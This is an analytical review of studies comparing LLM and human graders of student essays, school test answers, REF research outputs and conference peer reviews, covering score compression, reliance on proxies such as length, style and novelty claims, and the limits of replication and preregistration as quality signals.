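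Vocabulary range is the best candidate for part of that view. The human markers correlate at 0.47, so removing noise would make any correlation with a feature about 1.5 times as large, which isn't enough to turn a negligible relationship into a small-to-medium one. This looks like substitution, but the evidence is only a correlation, and models could reward some other quality that accompanies a wide vocabulary.

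It is harder to say whether length is an inherited proxy in these essays, and the answer seems to depend on how the analyst measures length. Corsi and colleagues found that it helped predict human marks too, but the OpRaise report, which groups the features differently, found that human graders responded little to any of them.

### Fifty bioscience essays

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found stronger compression. They chose 50 first-year essays of about 1,500 words from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these marks using the original markers' weights.

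The models' average overall marks looked plausible, ranging from 3.6 points below the human mean of 66.1 to 7.3 points above it, depending on the model and the prompt. But on individual essays, their overall marks were up to 24 points lower or 21 points higher than the human ones. On the criterion for organisation, the largest gap was 40 points.

The models hardly separated weak essays from strong ones. In the researchers' statistical model, an essay that a person had marked at 50 would get about 66 from an LLM, and one marked at 80 would get about 67. Part of this is again noise, because only one academic marked each essay, and essays with extreme marks tend to be those where the marker was unusually harsh or generous. A second human marker who correlated at 0.47 with the first would give those essays roughly 58 and 73. Human noise could therefore account for about half of the difference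 between the human and LLM spreads, but hardly for all of it. Kay and colleagues recommend comparing LLMs with a consensus of several markers, which would help to show how much of the difference is noise.

Kay and colleagues also tried to teach the models the local standard by supplying human marks, with or without the markers' comments. This helped modestly and inconsistently, and the average overall mark stayed roughly 2 to 5 points too high. Marking all the essays one after another in the same chat, with only the rubric, produced the highest averages and the most compressed marks. The researchers suspect that the models recalibrated as they went along, but did not analyse the order of the marks.

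Rubric wording may contribute. Many rubrics distinguish the top grades only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced markers learn how these words are applied locally, but an LLM doesn't have that experience to draw on.

### School essays

Machine and human marks often agree more closely than they did in these two studies. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found generally moderate to good agreement.

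Some evidence suggests that models reward length in student essays less than human raters do. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT and Llama models on 5,269 essays by American pupils and by undergraduates learning English. The models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and scored longer essays with minor spelling or grammar errors lower.

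The generous marks for short essays could mean that the models relied less on length, as Llama-3.1-70B seemed to do on the American essays that Kucia and colleagues studied. They could also come from compression, because short essays tend to get low human marks, and a grader that pulls every mark toward the middle will raise them even if it ignores length. The models' harshness toward small errors is more informative because it matches the experiment in which GPT-4 penalised bad grammar much more heavily than human experts did.

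How much people reward length also differs between settings. Human scores on the American school essays followed word count so closely that a machine's scores could not follow it much more closely. University markers seem to respond to length much less, so even a moderate preference for it in a machine stands out.

Compression can also look like bias against a group of pupils. In 2024, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, compared GPT-4o with human raters on 13,121 school essays, scored from 1 to 6. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) reported that GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8 and the human raters 3.7, a gap of 0.9 points. For Asian American pupils, the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of 1.1. According to FutureEd, the ETS researchers did not know the cause but considered the extra penalty too large to ignore.

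Human raters scored Asian American pupils 0.6 points above the overall average, while GPT-4o scored them 0.4 points above it, so they lost a third of their lead. A grader that shrank every difference by a third would produce this result without responding to anything connected with ethnicity. The Hechinger Report points to 1,221 essays in the full table of scores that people gave a 5 and GPT-4o gave a 3, which shows how severe GPT-4o could be with good essays. But the averages also fit a specific bias, such as one against a writing style more common in one group. A test that changed only the essays' style could distinguish the two explanations.

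### The Texas scoring engine

Texas uses an engine fitted to human scores to mark most written answers on its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The state began using the engine in December 2023, after a redesign of the tests had increased the number of open questions six- or sevenfold. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that developers first fitted it to 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. During each test, they refit it to a random sample of new answers.

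The Texas scoring engine's design follows Page's fairly closely. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine measures features such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, as well as features related to meaning. Two human raters each give an essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling, for a total of up to 10. The engine imitates this procedure, using one model to predict the first rater's scores and another to predict the second's.

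The state requires the engine to match human scores as often as human raters match each other. On short answers in a random sample from spring 2024, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 84.8% of the time. The comparison favours the engine a little, because it was compared with final scores in which an expert had already resolved disagreements. As in the worked example, a fitted machine can reach this level of agreement whether or not it has copied a bias from the raters.

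Machine marking does not always compress scores the way the LLMs did. The spread of the engine's essay scores was between 0.92 and 1.03 times that of the human scores. The engine awards the most probable score instead of an average, and its developers check that its scores are distributed like the human ones.

### What the rescoring figures show

School districts can ask for a person to rescore a test, and they pay $50 only if the score stays the same. KSAT reports 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2024 count may be incomplete, because Dallas says it alone sent more than 4,600 answers for review that year.

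In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. The engine had originally assigned 58% of them and people the other 42%. But the engine also scores most responses. In spring 2024, it alone determined the scores of about 72% of 9.7 million responses, and people determined the rest. If the shares were similar in 2026, a score assigned by a person was about twice as likely to be raised as one assigned by the engine.

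That does not show that the engine is better. People receive a random tenth of the responses, plus unusual ones and those on which the engine has low confidence. Low-confidence responses, about 16% of the total in 2024, often lie on the border between two scores. Any second marker is more likely to change a borderline score, whoever assigned it.

Districts also choose which tests to submit for rescoring. KSAT describes one San Antonio district that used its own statistical model to pick 60 tests, and another that submitted four, three of which received higher scores. In 2026, the state began to rescore essays automatically, at no charge, when a pupil was one point short of the next performance level. One district then submitted tests from pupils who were two points short. A fair comparison would need the success rates of requests for machine-scored and human-scored answers, but the 58% and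 42% are shares of only the successful requests.

News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that scores can only rise or stay the same on review, so the figures show only the disagreements that favour the pupil. The engine and the human raters gave different totals for ideas on 41% to 51% of essays in the 2024 random sample. If half of those disagreements favoured the pupil, rescoring randomly chosen essays would raise about 20% to 25% of the scores for ideas. The actual success rate in 2026 was at most about 21%, down from 28% in the figures available in July 2025. The comparison is rough because rescoring also covers conventions and short answers, but a rate near 21% could arise even if neither marker were biased or more accurate than the other.

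Human raters also often disagree with each other. In the same sample, pairs of raters gave different scores for ideas on 31% to 40% of essays, even though they had only four scores to choose from. In a July 2025 ruling against a group of school districts, the chief justice of a Texas court wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

The random sample is better evidence than the requests, because nobody chose its essays for their chance of improvement and the human score could be lower than the engine's. The engine's average for ideas was slightly higher than the human average in seven of eight grades. For conventions, it was higher in four grades and lower in four. The engine was not generally harsher than the human raters in 2024, though the Texas Education Agency's figures can't reveal an error that both made.

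In 2025, Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85% came back higher, almost 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Random disagreement should raise no more than half of the scores, and districts carefully choosing which tests to submit would hardly explain such large increases on a ten-point scale.

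Fixed rules for assigning zeros are one possible cause of the 2025 increases. In 2024, the scoring system automatically gave a zero to essays that had fewer than nine words or mostly copied the reading passage or the question. These two rules gave zeros to 15% of third-grade essays, none of which went to a person in the normal process. Both rules are crude proxies that officials wrote, rather than ones a machine learned from human marks. The rescoring figures don't show whether such rules caused the increases, or how many of those tests the engine had scored.

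Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* reports that a separate correction in September 2026 gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit for answers of a number, a word or a short phrase. That is about twice the number of raised scores, 13,300. Content experts had reviewed answers that did not fit the original scoring rules, and might, for example, accept "ferst" for "first". The automated engine had scored none of these answers, so the correction is not evidence of how accurate the engine is.

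## How machine and human judgements compare on published and submitted research

The largest collection of expert grades for published research comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise in which UK universities submit their best work for assessment. The results help determine how much public research funding each university receives. In the 2021 round, at least two experts, usually professors or other senior researchers, graded each journal article from one star (nationally relevant) to four stars (world leading) for originality, significance and rigour.

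The organisers destroyed the individual grades. They published only the share of each department's work at each level, so researchers who test LLMs on these articles usually give every article its department's average score (Thelwall and Yang, 2025, *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*). If 40% of a department's work received four stars, 50% three and 10% two, each of its articles gets a score of 3.3.

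This substitute hides all differences between articles from the same department. It may also reward a grader for recognising strong departments. An LLM that favoured any abstract describing a large clinical trial would do well if such trials came mainly from highly rated departments, even if it couldn't tell a department's good papers from its weak ones.

### Scores from a title and an abstract

Thelwall and Yang summarise earlier studies in which ChatGPT read only an article's title and abstract. In most fields, its scores followed the departmental averages more closely than long-term citation rates did. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* that some REF panels could consult citation data, which should have given citations an advantage in those fields. ChatGPT's scores are useful only for ranking articles, because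 most cluster around three stars. Averaging scores from repeated requests improves the ranking.

Giving a model the full text of a paper instead of just the abstract seems to add little. Langfeldt and colleagues obtained 58 articles by staff of the University of Sheffield's Information School and the school's private ratings of them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT scored each article 30 times from its abstract and 30 times from its full text. The scores correlated moderately with the school's ratings, and neither input was consistently better. The researchers conclude that the models guess quality instead of evaluating it.

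That conclusion is plausible, but the correlations don't prove it. With 58 articles, the comparison could easily miss a real advantage of the full text. A good abstract reports a study's design and main result, and other reviewers had checked these papers before publication. LLMs can also have trouble finding relevant information in long documents, so a model might try to use the full text and fail.

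The models' written reports are stronger evidence. When ChatGPT was given only an abstract, it did not allow for this and criticised papers for leaving out details that the full text contained, such as how the researchers had analysed their data. A human reviewer judged that one study's results would matter only locally, while Gemini credited the same study with "international excellence". Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that low scores are hard for LLMs to predict because authors present their own work favourably and the models have no independent view of what the field needs. The models may therefore be using authors' descriptions of their own work as a proxy for its importance.

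### Long sentences and long words

If the models guess from abstracts, an abstract's style could affect the score. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, examined this in 99,277 REF articles. They averaged scores from three ChatGPT models, with several requests per model, and correlated the averages with the length and readability of the abstracts.

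They also had individual human scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life sciences fields. The table shows how strongly each set of scores correlated with average sentence length in words. The last column shows how closely two experts would agree if random error in the human scores were the only reason for the gap.

| Field | ChatGPT scores | Human scores | Correlation between two experts if noise explained the gap |
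|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.306 | 0.150 | 0.24 |
| Public health | 0.233 | 0.071 | 0.09 |
| Allied health professions | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.10 |
| Psychology | 0.208 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Biological sciences | 0.030 | −0.005 | No clear relation in either |
| Agriculture | 0.188 | 0.055 | 0.09 |

Noise matters here because ChatGPT's scores are averages over many runs, while each human score is a single estimate. A correlation based on 500 articles is uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction, so noise could explain the gap in clinical medicine if we considered that field by itself. Noise is much less likely to explain similar gaps in five fields, unless experts barely agree with each other. ChatGPT therefore seems to amplify a weak human association between long sentences and good research.

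However, all the human scores in this comparison came from one person, Thelwall, who works in a school of information and journalism. He also studies how style affects LLM scores, so he may have been unusually careful not to reward style. Specialists in medicine might have responded differently.

The full set of articles covers all 34 REF fields but relies on departmental averages, which exaggerate the gap between the human and ChatGPT correlations. In clinical medicine, the correlation between human scores and sentence length was 0.039 in the full set instead of 0.150, while ChatGPT's fell only from 0.306 to 0.266. This helps explain why ChatGPT's scores rose with the reading level of the abstract in 23 fields, while the departmental averages did so in only 9.

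Cases where a text feature correlates in opposite directions with the two sets of scores are more informative, because noise can weaken a correlation but does not tend to reverse it. In philosophy, ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with longer words (0.211), but the departmental averages were lower for abstracts with a higher reading level (−0.112). In modern languages, the averages were higher for abstracts with shorter sentences (−0.198), a pattern largely missing from ChatGPT's scores. These results suggest that in some humanities fields ChatGPT preferred complex language when the experts did not. Confirming this would require individual grades, since departments that write plainly may be better for other reasons.

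ChatGPT tended to give longer abstracts higher scores in 22 fields, including history (0.218), but lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine (−0.311). Medical journals often impose a fixed structure and strict word limits, so length may indicate something different in medical abstracts.

The readability results contain an error. For clinical medicine, the text gives ChatGPT's correlation with reading level as 0.329 and with syllables per word as 0.220, but the tables reverse these figures. The results for all 34 fields match the text, which suggests that the headings of two tables are swapped. The figures for words per sentence are the same in the text and the tables.

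ChatGPT could have learned to value complex language from academic writing. Kousha and Thelwall cite research on 4.3 million papers in which articles with more complex abstracts received more citations. But in several biomedical and physical sciences in the REF data, citation rates were weakly and usually negatively related to complexity, while ChatGPT's scores rose with it. Kousha and Thelwall also suggest that the model may have seen many poor manuscripts in plain prose, or learned from non-academic text that difficult language impresses people. It would then have inherited the proxy from people other than the experts whose judgements it is supposed to reproduce.

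### Journals, countries and claims of novelty

Thelwall and Kurt's regression analysis, summarised by Kousha and Thelwall, found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles from high-impact journals and from certain countries. ChatGPT wasn't given the journal or the authors' addresses, and another test found that it can rarely identify an article's journal from the title and abstract. The higher scores may reflect topics, methods or writing that are more common in those journals and countries, or better research. Unlike the experiments that varied only the university's name, the regression can't separate these explanations.

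Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of 99,245 REF articles for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty, such as "report the first". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one. ChatGPT scored those abstracts 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher overall, depending on the broad subject area.

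Most of the advantage came from ChatGPT's separate score for originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. ChatGPT may have accepted the authors' claims of novelty, but abstracts that claim a first discovery may also describe more original research.

Kousha and Thelwall tried to separate these explanations by comparing each article's rank under ChatGPT with its department's rank in the REF. Articles with novelty phrases ranked higher under ChatGPT in 33 of 34 fields. But a department's average is the same for all its articles, so even a perfect grader would tend to place a truly original article above its department's rank. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT was more impressed by the phrases than experts were.

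Experiments provide better evidence. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which M. Li and colleagues had LLMs rewrite 120 conference submissions to make their novelty claims bolder or more cautious. Under a standard prompt, five LLM reviewers generally gave higher scores to the bolder versions and lower scores to the cautious ones, though the size of the effect varied. This shows that LLM reviewers rely on wording. Human reviewers may also reward bold claims, but the experiment doesn't show that LLMs inherited the habit from them.

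LLMs can also respond to claims of novelty without sharing human judgements of what is novel. In another study they cite, Machado had ChatGPT-4o choose between pairs of proposals drawn from 139 submitted to the Austrian Science Fund. Proposals that human reviewers rated more novel were more likely to be funded, but no more likely to win ChatGPT's comparisons.

Some defects are hardly visible in a paper's presentation. Kousha and Thelwall report that ChatGPT's quality reports on retracted articles mentioned neither the retraction nor the problems behind it, and that other LLMs mostly failed to recognise well-known retracted articles from their titles and abstracts. An expert who saw only an abstract might miss the problems too, since fabricated data can produce an ordinary summary. Still, these failures confirm that a high score is weak evidence that the results are true.

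### Statements about research environments

The best candidate for an inherited proxy in the REF comes from the separate statement each department submits about its staff, income, facilities and strategy. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, compared expert grades for 1,872 of these statements with scores from ChatGPT-4o-mini. They could use the actual expert grades because the REF published a result for each department's environment. The correlation exceeded 0.7 in 14 fields and was between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13.

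There are signs that the experts themselves relied on proxies. Members of earlier panels said they had trouble "separating quality in research environment from quality in writing about it". Kousha and colleagues also cite Pinar and Unlu's analysis of the 2014 round. In that analysis, universities in the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, tended to receive higher grades even after adjustment for income and size, as did departments with a member on the panel.

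ChatGPT therefore agrees closely with experts on a task where reputation and good writing probably influenced them. It may have inherited their reliance on these proxies, but the agreement could also come from facts in the statements about income and staff, which a fair grader should use. Researchers could test for inheritance by removing signs of the university's identity, or by rewriting weak statements in the style of strong ones, and asking both people and ChatGPT to grade the results.

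### AI assistance at conferences

The machine learning conference ICLR ran a trial in 2025 that gave randomly chosen reviewers AI feedback on their draft reviews of submitted papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews and that 27% of reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. The trial shows that an LLM can influence what human reviewers write, but because the system commented on reviews and did not grade papers, the results don't show which proxies the LLM relies on when it judges research.

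*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at another conference, ICML, in 2026. The organisers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy that either banned LLMs or allowed limited use. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, but scores and decisions hardly changed. The experiment measured the effect of permitting LLMs, which may be smaller than the effect of using them, because some reviewers with permission may not have used one and ICML caught others using one after they had agreed not to.

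The AAAI conference went further and supplied complete AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers' system reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered the full review phase, in less than a day and for less than a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and then criticised and revised its own review. Each AI review was clearly labelled, appeared beside at least two human ones, and contained no score or recommendation.

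In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantages were for finding technical errors (0.67) and raising new points (0.61). But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. Of the committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have had trouble finding, and 49% that it missed points a person would probably have caught.

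The survey was voluntary, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. Ratings of reviews also rely on proxies. Respondents called the AI reviews more thorough, but a long list of objections can look thorough even if many are trivial. Because the reviews had no scores, the pilot can't show whether the system would have ranked the papers as human reviewers did.

### Generous ratings for weak papers

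Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, collected over 125,000 pairs of papers and scored reviews from the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and used word frequencies to detect text that an LLM had helped to write. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews rated ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, which looked like a preference for LLM-assisted writing.

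Most of that preference disappeared in comparisons of different reviews of the same paper. LLM-assisted reviews then scored ordinary papers 0.24 points higher than other reviews did and LLM-assisted papers 0.34 points higher, and the difference between those two gaps was not clearly distinguishable from chance. LLM-assisted reviews gave generous scores to weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones.

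To measure a paper's quality independently, Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and compared the remaining reviews with it. When that review rated the paper 3 or less out of 10, ratings in LLM-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in other human reviews. The gap almost vanished for better papers. Noise in the set-aside rating can't explain the gap, because it affects the comparison equally for both kinds of review. In the essay studies, by contrast, noise in a single human mark could make a machine appear to compress the scale.

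This may be due to the reviewers rather than the LLMs, since people who use LLMs may have less time or expertise and may rate weak papers generously for that reason. The ICML experiment fits this explanation because permission to use LLMs hardly changed scores, although the experiment allowed only limited use.

Sharma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without a human reviewer. It gave sampled ICLR papers ratings almost entirely between 6 and 7, whatever the human reviewers thought of them. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a paper's human reviews and asked it to make the final decision, it was much stricter, accepting 19.1% of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. How favourably it judges papers therefore seems to depend on the task and the information it receives.

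### Reviews that resemble each other

Conferences assign several reviewers to a paper partly because each may notice something different. To test whether LLMs preserve that variety, Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR papers, then scored how similar the reviews were in meaning and wording. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The gap was larger when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries alone don't explain it.

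The AI reviewers also repeated themselves from paper to paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The human reviews came from many people, and a single person reviewing 60 papers would probably repeat some phrases too. But the comparison is relevant to a conference considering replacing many reviewers with one or two models.

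In actual ICLR 2026 reviews, the difference was much smaller. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. People who generate reviews use different models and prompts, which may preserve some variety. Some of the reviews presumed to be human may also have involved an LLM.

Baumann and colleagues found that scores from AI reviewers correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. As with many of the student essays, noise in the human scores probably doesn't explain so large a gap. The models therefore seem to share standards, or errors, that human reviewers do not.

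Human scores also predicted acceptance better, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.71 for scores from AI-generated reviews. This is weaker evidence about quality. Only about a fifth of the reviews were AI-generated, so many papers probably had several human scores to average and only one AI score. The decision-makers had also read the reviews and may have discounted those that looked machine-written.

*ScholarPeer* (2026) suggests that the loss of variety depends on the AI reviewer's design. On its diversity measure, human committees scored 0.43, a system that combines several AI agents scored 0.31, and models fine-tuned for reviewing scored 0.01 to 0.02. Theory would predict the fine-tuned models' low scores if fine-tuning teaches them to write typical reviews, because a typical review leaves out whatever only one reviewer would notice.

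AI reviewers also examine appendices, which people tend to skip. *Twice-Told Critiques* cites work by Ghosh and colleagues in which LLM reviewers drew more than half their criticisms from the appendix. In sampled ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms drawn from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. This may improve reviews, because a flaw in an appendix can be serious, but it could also encourage reviewers to treat a long list of small faults as a sign of a weak paper.

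### Human and machine literature reviews

The largest disagreement between experts and an LLM judge came from a comparison of human and AI drafts. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 researchers to compare anonymous literature reviews on AI topics within their expertise, some written by people and the rest by nine AI systems. The experts ranked the human drafts first for coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. On overall usefulness, the AI drafts won only 23% of the 904 comparisons with human drafts that had a clear winner.

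An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, then compared 500 of the same pairs. It ranked the human drafts eighth of ten for overall usefulness, 2,180 Elo points behind those from GPT-5.2. It agreed more often with a second LLM judge (75%) than with the experts (61%).

In the published ratings, the judge disagreed with the experts mainly about the human drafts. Without those drafts, the judge's and the experts' rankings of the AI systems for overall usefulness correlate at about 0.97. The judge's scores predicted which AI system the experts would prefer but did not reflect what they valued in human work. A developer who tested the judge only on machine drafts would have missed this problem.

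Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a preference for fluent, model-like prose. That would be substitution, since the experts preferred the human drafts. The explanation also fits the earlier experiment, in which LLM reviewers raised their scores after an LLM had rephrased a paper. The smaller effect in Sharma and colleagues' data does not necessarily contradict it, because the papers they classed as LLM-assisted could be mostly human writing.

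The experts' guidelines also warned them not to give too much weight to fluency or the number of citations, while the judge received only a minimal prompt. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of expert verdicts and research suggestions from human drafts to the prompt, the correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings of overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The judge's preference may therefore be partly a default that better instructions can change. To test whether prose caused the original ranking, researchers could have an LLM rephrase the human drafts without changing their content, then ask both the judge and the experts to compare them again.

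## AI tools that judge research by its methods, significance or citations

GPT-4o-mini favoured papers from prestigious universities without being instructed to. Other AI graders use a proxy by design. Their developers choose a feature they associate with good science, such as an analysis plan fixed in advance or a high citation count, and build a tool that looks for it.

Hullman used an AI-assisted search and followed citations to find 40 papers from the previous two years on AI and scientific evaluation. She kept the 23 that explicitly linked something a machine can detect to research quality. The table groups the proxies those papers proposed.

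| What the tool checks | Signs of quality |
|---|---|
| Reported results | The authors' code and data, or the description of the methods alone, reproduce the published numbers. The paper gives every setting, and its conclusions trace back to evidence. |
| Stability | A similar result appears in new data, under different analytical choices, or when an LLM repeats the same analysis. |
| Statistical inference | The authors fixed their analysis plan in advance, and the results are statistically significant. |
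| Novelty and coverage | The work adds something to earlier research and cites the important related papers. |

The entry for statistical significance is debatable. Its only source is the checklist in *The Story is Not the Science*, by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026). The paper describes the most common failure of consistency as "missing statistical significance", so the checklist item may be about whether researchers tested for significance, not whether the result was significant.

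Hullman's main complaint is that this literature mixes two kinds of filter. An integrity filter checks that a paper is what it claims to be. Invented references, or code that can't produce the reported numbers, are problems whatever the topic. Passing such a check is only weak evidence of the paper's worth. An epistemic filter uses signs of rigour to rank, reject or prioritise papers as more or less valuable. For example, she describes a proposal to score papers on methodological rigour and the coherence of their arguments, and use the scores to decide which ones people will review.

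Her historical example is Copernicus's model of the solar system, which was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have ranked it lower. She examines three popular proxies in detail.

### Robustness across many analyses

In one study, 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. A multiverse analysis shows this kind of variation within one paper by running every reasonable combination of analytical choices and reporting all the results.

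AI makes it easy to run such an analysis, but also to run thousands and publish only the best one. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which economics papers, which now report roughly 50 checks, would have to report about 7,000 to keep the same rate of false discoveries.

The share of analyses that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true, because the analyses aren't a random sample of anything. Suppose an analysis of a drug trial is valid only if it adjusts for patients' age, and 30 of 100 analyses do so. If those 30 find a benefit and the other 70 do not, a majority rule rejects a sound result.

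An unsound result passes a multiverse analysis when every analysis in it shares the same flaw. For example, if the questions in an AI benchmark leaked into a model's training data, the model will look capable however researchers analyse its scores. Researchers need knowledge of the subject to decide which analyses to include, and experts in the same field often disagree about the choice.

### Replication

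Reproducing a result means getting the same numbers from the same data and code, while replicating it means getting a similar result from new data. According to *Reproducible Research* (2020), reproducibility addresses the integrity of the analysis, and replication addresses whether the scientific claim is true. Hullman accepts reproducibility as a basic requirement but disputes that replication settles whether a claim is true.

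A replication is commonly counted as successful if it finds a statistically significant result in the original direction. A real effect can easily miss this mark. If the true effect is 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold, a perfect repeat of the study will reach significance only half the time. A claim may also fail because it is too broad, as when a method that improves performance on one benchmark is claimed to work in general.

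False results can replicate reliably. Hullman cites a simulation in which large measurement errors made a false effect replicate often. In machine learning, a new method can beat the baselines every time because nobody tuned the baselines properly.

Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, make a further objection to replication rates. Replications usually differ in their participants, equipment or procedure, and each version of an experiment may have its own chance of success. If all the replications in a series share one such chance, drawn at random from the possible versions, the variance of the estimated success rate is

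μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m]

where m is the number of replications, μ is the average chance of success across versions, and ρ measures how much that chance varies, from 0 to 1. As m grows, the variance approaches μ(1 − μ)ρ instead of zero. With μ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the estimate still has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points after unlimited replications. With ρ = 0.3, it is 22 points. Buzbas and Devezer conclude that researchers may be unable to distinguish a result that replicates 80% of the time from one that replicates 20% of the time.

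That conclusion depends heavily on the shared chance of success. In a second model, which Buzbas and Devezer consider closer to real practice, each laboratory makes its own choices and so has its own chance of success. If each of m laboratories contributes one yes-or-no verdict and their average chance of success is μ, the variance of the replication rate is μ(1 − μ)/m, which does shrink to zero as laboratories are added. Fifty laboratories would give a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, enough to tell 80% from 20%. The verdicts still wouldn't show how much the laboratories' chances differ, or which of the two models applies. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a replication rate as a fixed property of a result, but it doesn't show that replication is uninformative.

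### Preregistration

A preregistered analysis plan lets readers tell which analyses the researchers planned and which they thought of later. Human reviewers seldom check the plan. Hullman cites a study of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14% of which had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration. An AI tool could compare every paper with its plan.

She objects to treating having a plan as a sign of quality. Many valid methods use the same data more than once and correct for it, for example by adjusting for the number of tests or holding some data back. Exploratory work can't always have a plan, because its purpose is to find out what to ask. A tool that required preregistration would mark down such studies even if their conclusions were correct and suitably cautious.

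A plan also doesn't protect against a bad measure or a confounded design. If researchers announce in advance that they will compare two teaching methods, but all the better pupils get the same one, the researchers can follow their plan exactly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### How much significance and replication tell a reviewer

Hullman used a simulation to show that a proxy's value depends on the question. She simulated original studies and exact replications from a model of the strength of evidence in psychology, which had been fitted to 100 replication studies. In the model, a study's test statistic is its true signal-to-noise ratio (the size of the true effect divided by the standard error) plus random error.

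A simulated reviewer decides whether to flag each study. In one version, it should flag studies whose signal-to-noise ratio is below 2.8, the level at which a study has an 80% chance of reaching significance. In the other, it should flag those that report an effect in the wrong direction. A wrong flag and a missed flag count equally as mistakes. The table shows how often the best possible reviewer decides correctly.

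| What the reviewer knows about the study | Is the signal strong enough? | Is the direction right? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Whether the result was significant | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Whether it replicated | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

Significance and replication help with the first question, especially together. They don't improve decisions about direction, because the best decision is always to leave the study unflagged. A reviewer with no other information flags none of the studies, since 78.3% of them have the direction right. A failed replication makes a wrong direction more likely, but the probability doesn't exceed one half, so the reviewer still has no reason to flag the study. Both signals might be useful to a journal that wanted to flag every study with more than a 10% chance of a wrong direction.

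The figures also imply that more than four in ten significant results come from weak studies. The gain of 4.9 points is the share of studies that are significant and strong minus the share that are significant and weak. Strong studies make up 20.6% of the total, and at least four-fifths of them reach significance, so significant but weak studies must make up roughly 12% to 16%.

These numbers are specific to one model of one set of psychology studies. The simulation assumes exact replications and treats random noise as the only source of error. If a confounded design pushed an effect in the wrong direction, repeating the study would reproduce the mistake.

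### The case for automated checks

Proponents reply that human reviewers miss errors that a machine could find by running the code. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system based on the coding assistant Claude Code, and tested it on 30 research projects on how neural networks work internally. AI research agents had produced 20 of the projects and people the other 10. The system compared each project's claims with its code, tried to reproduce the results, and tested whether the findings held for other models or data.

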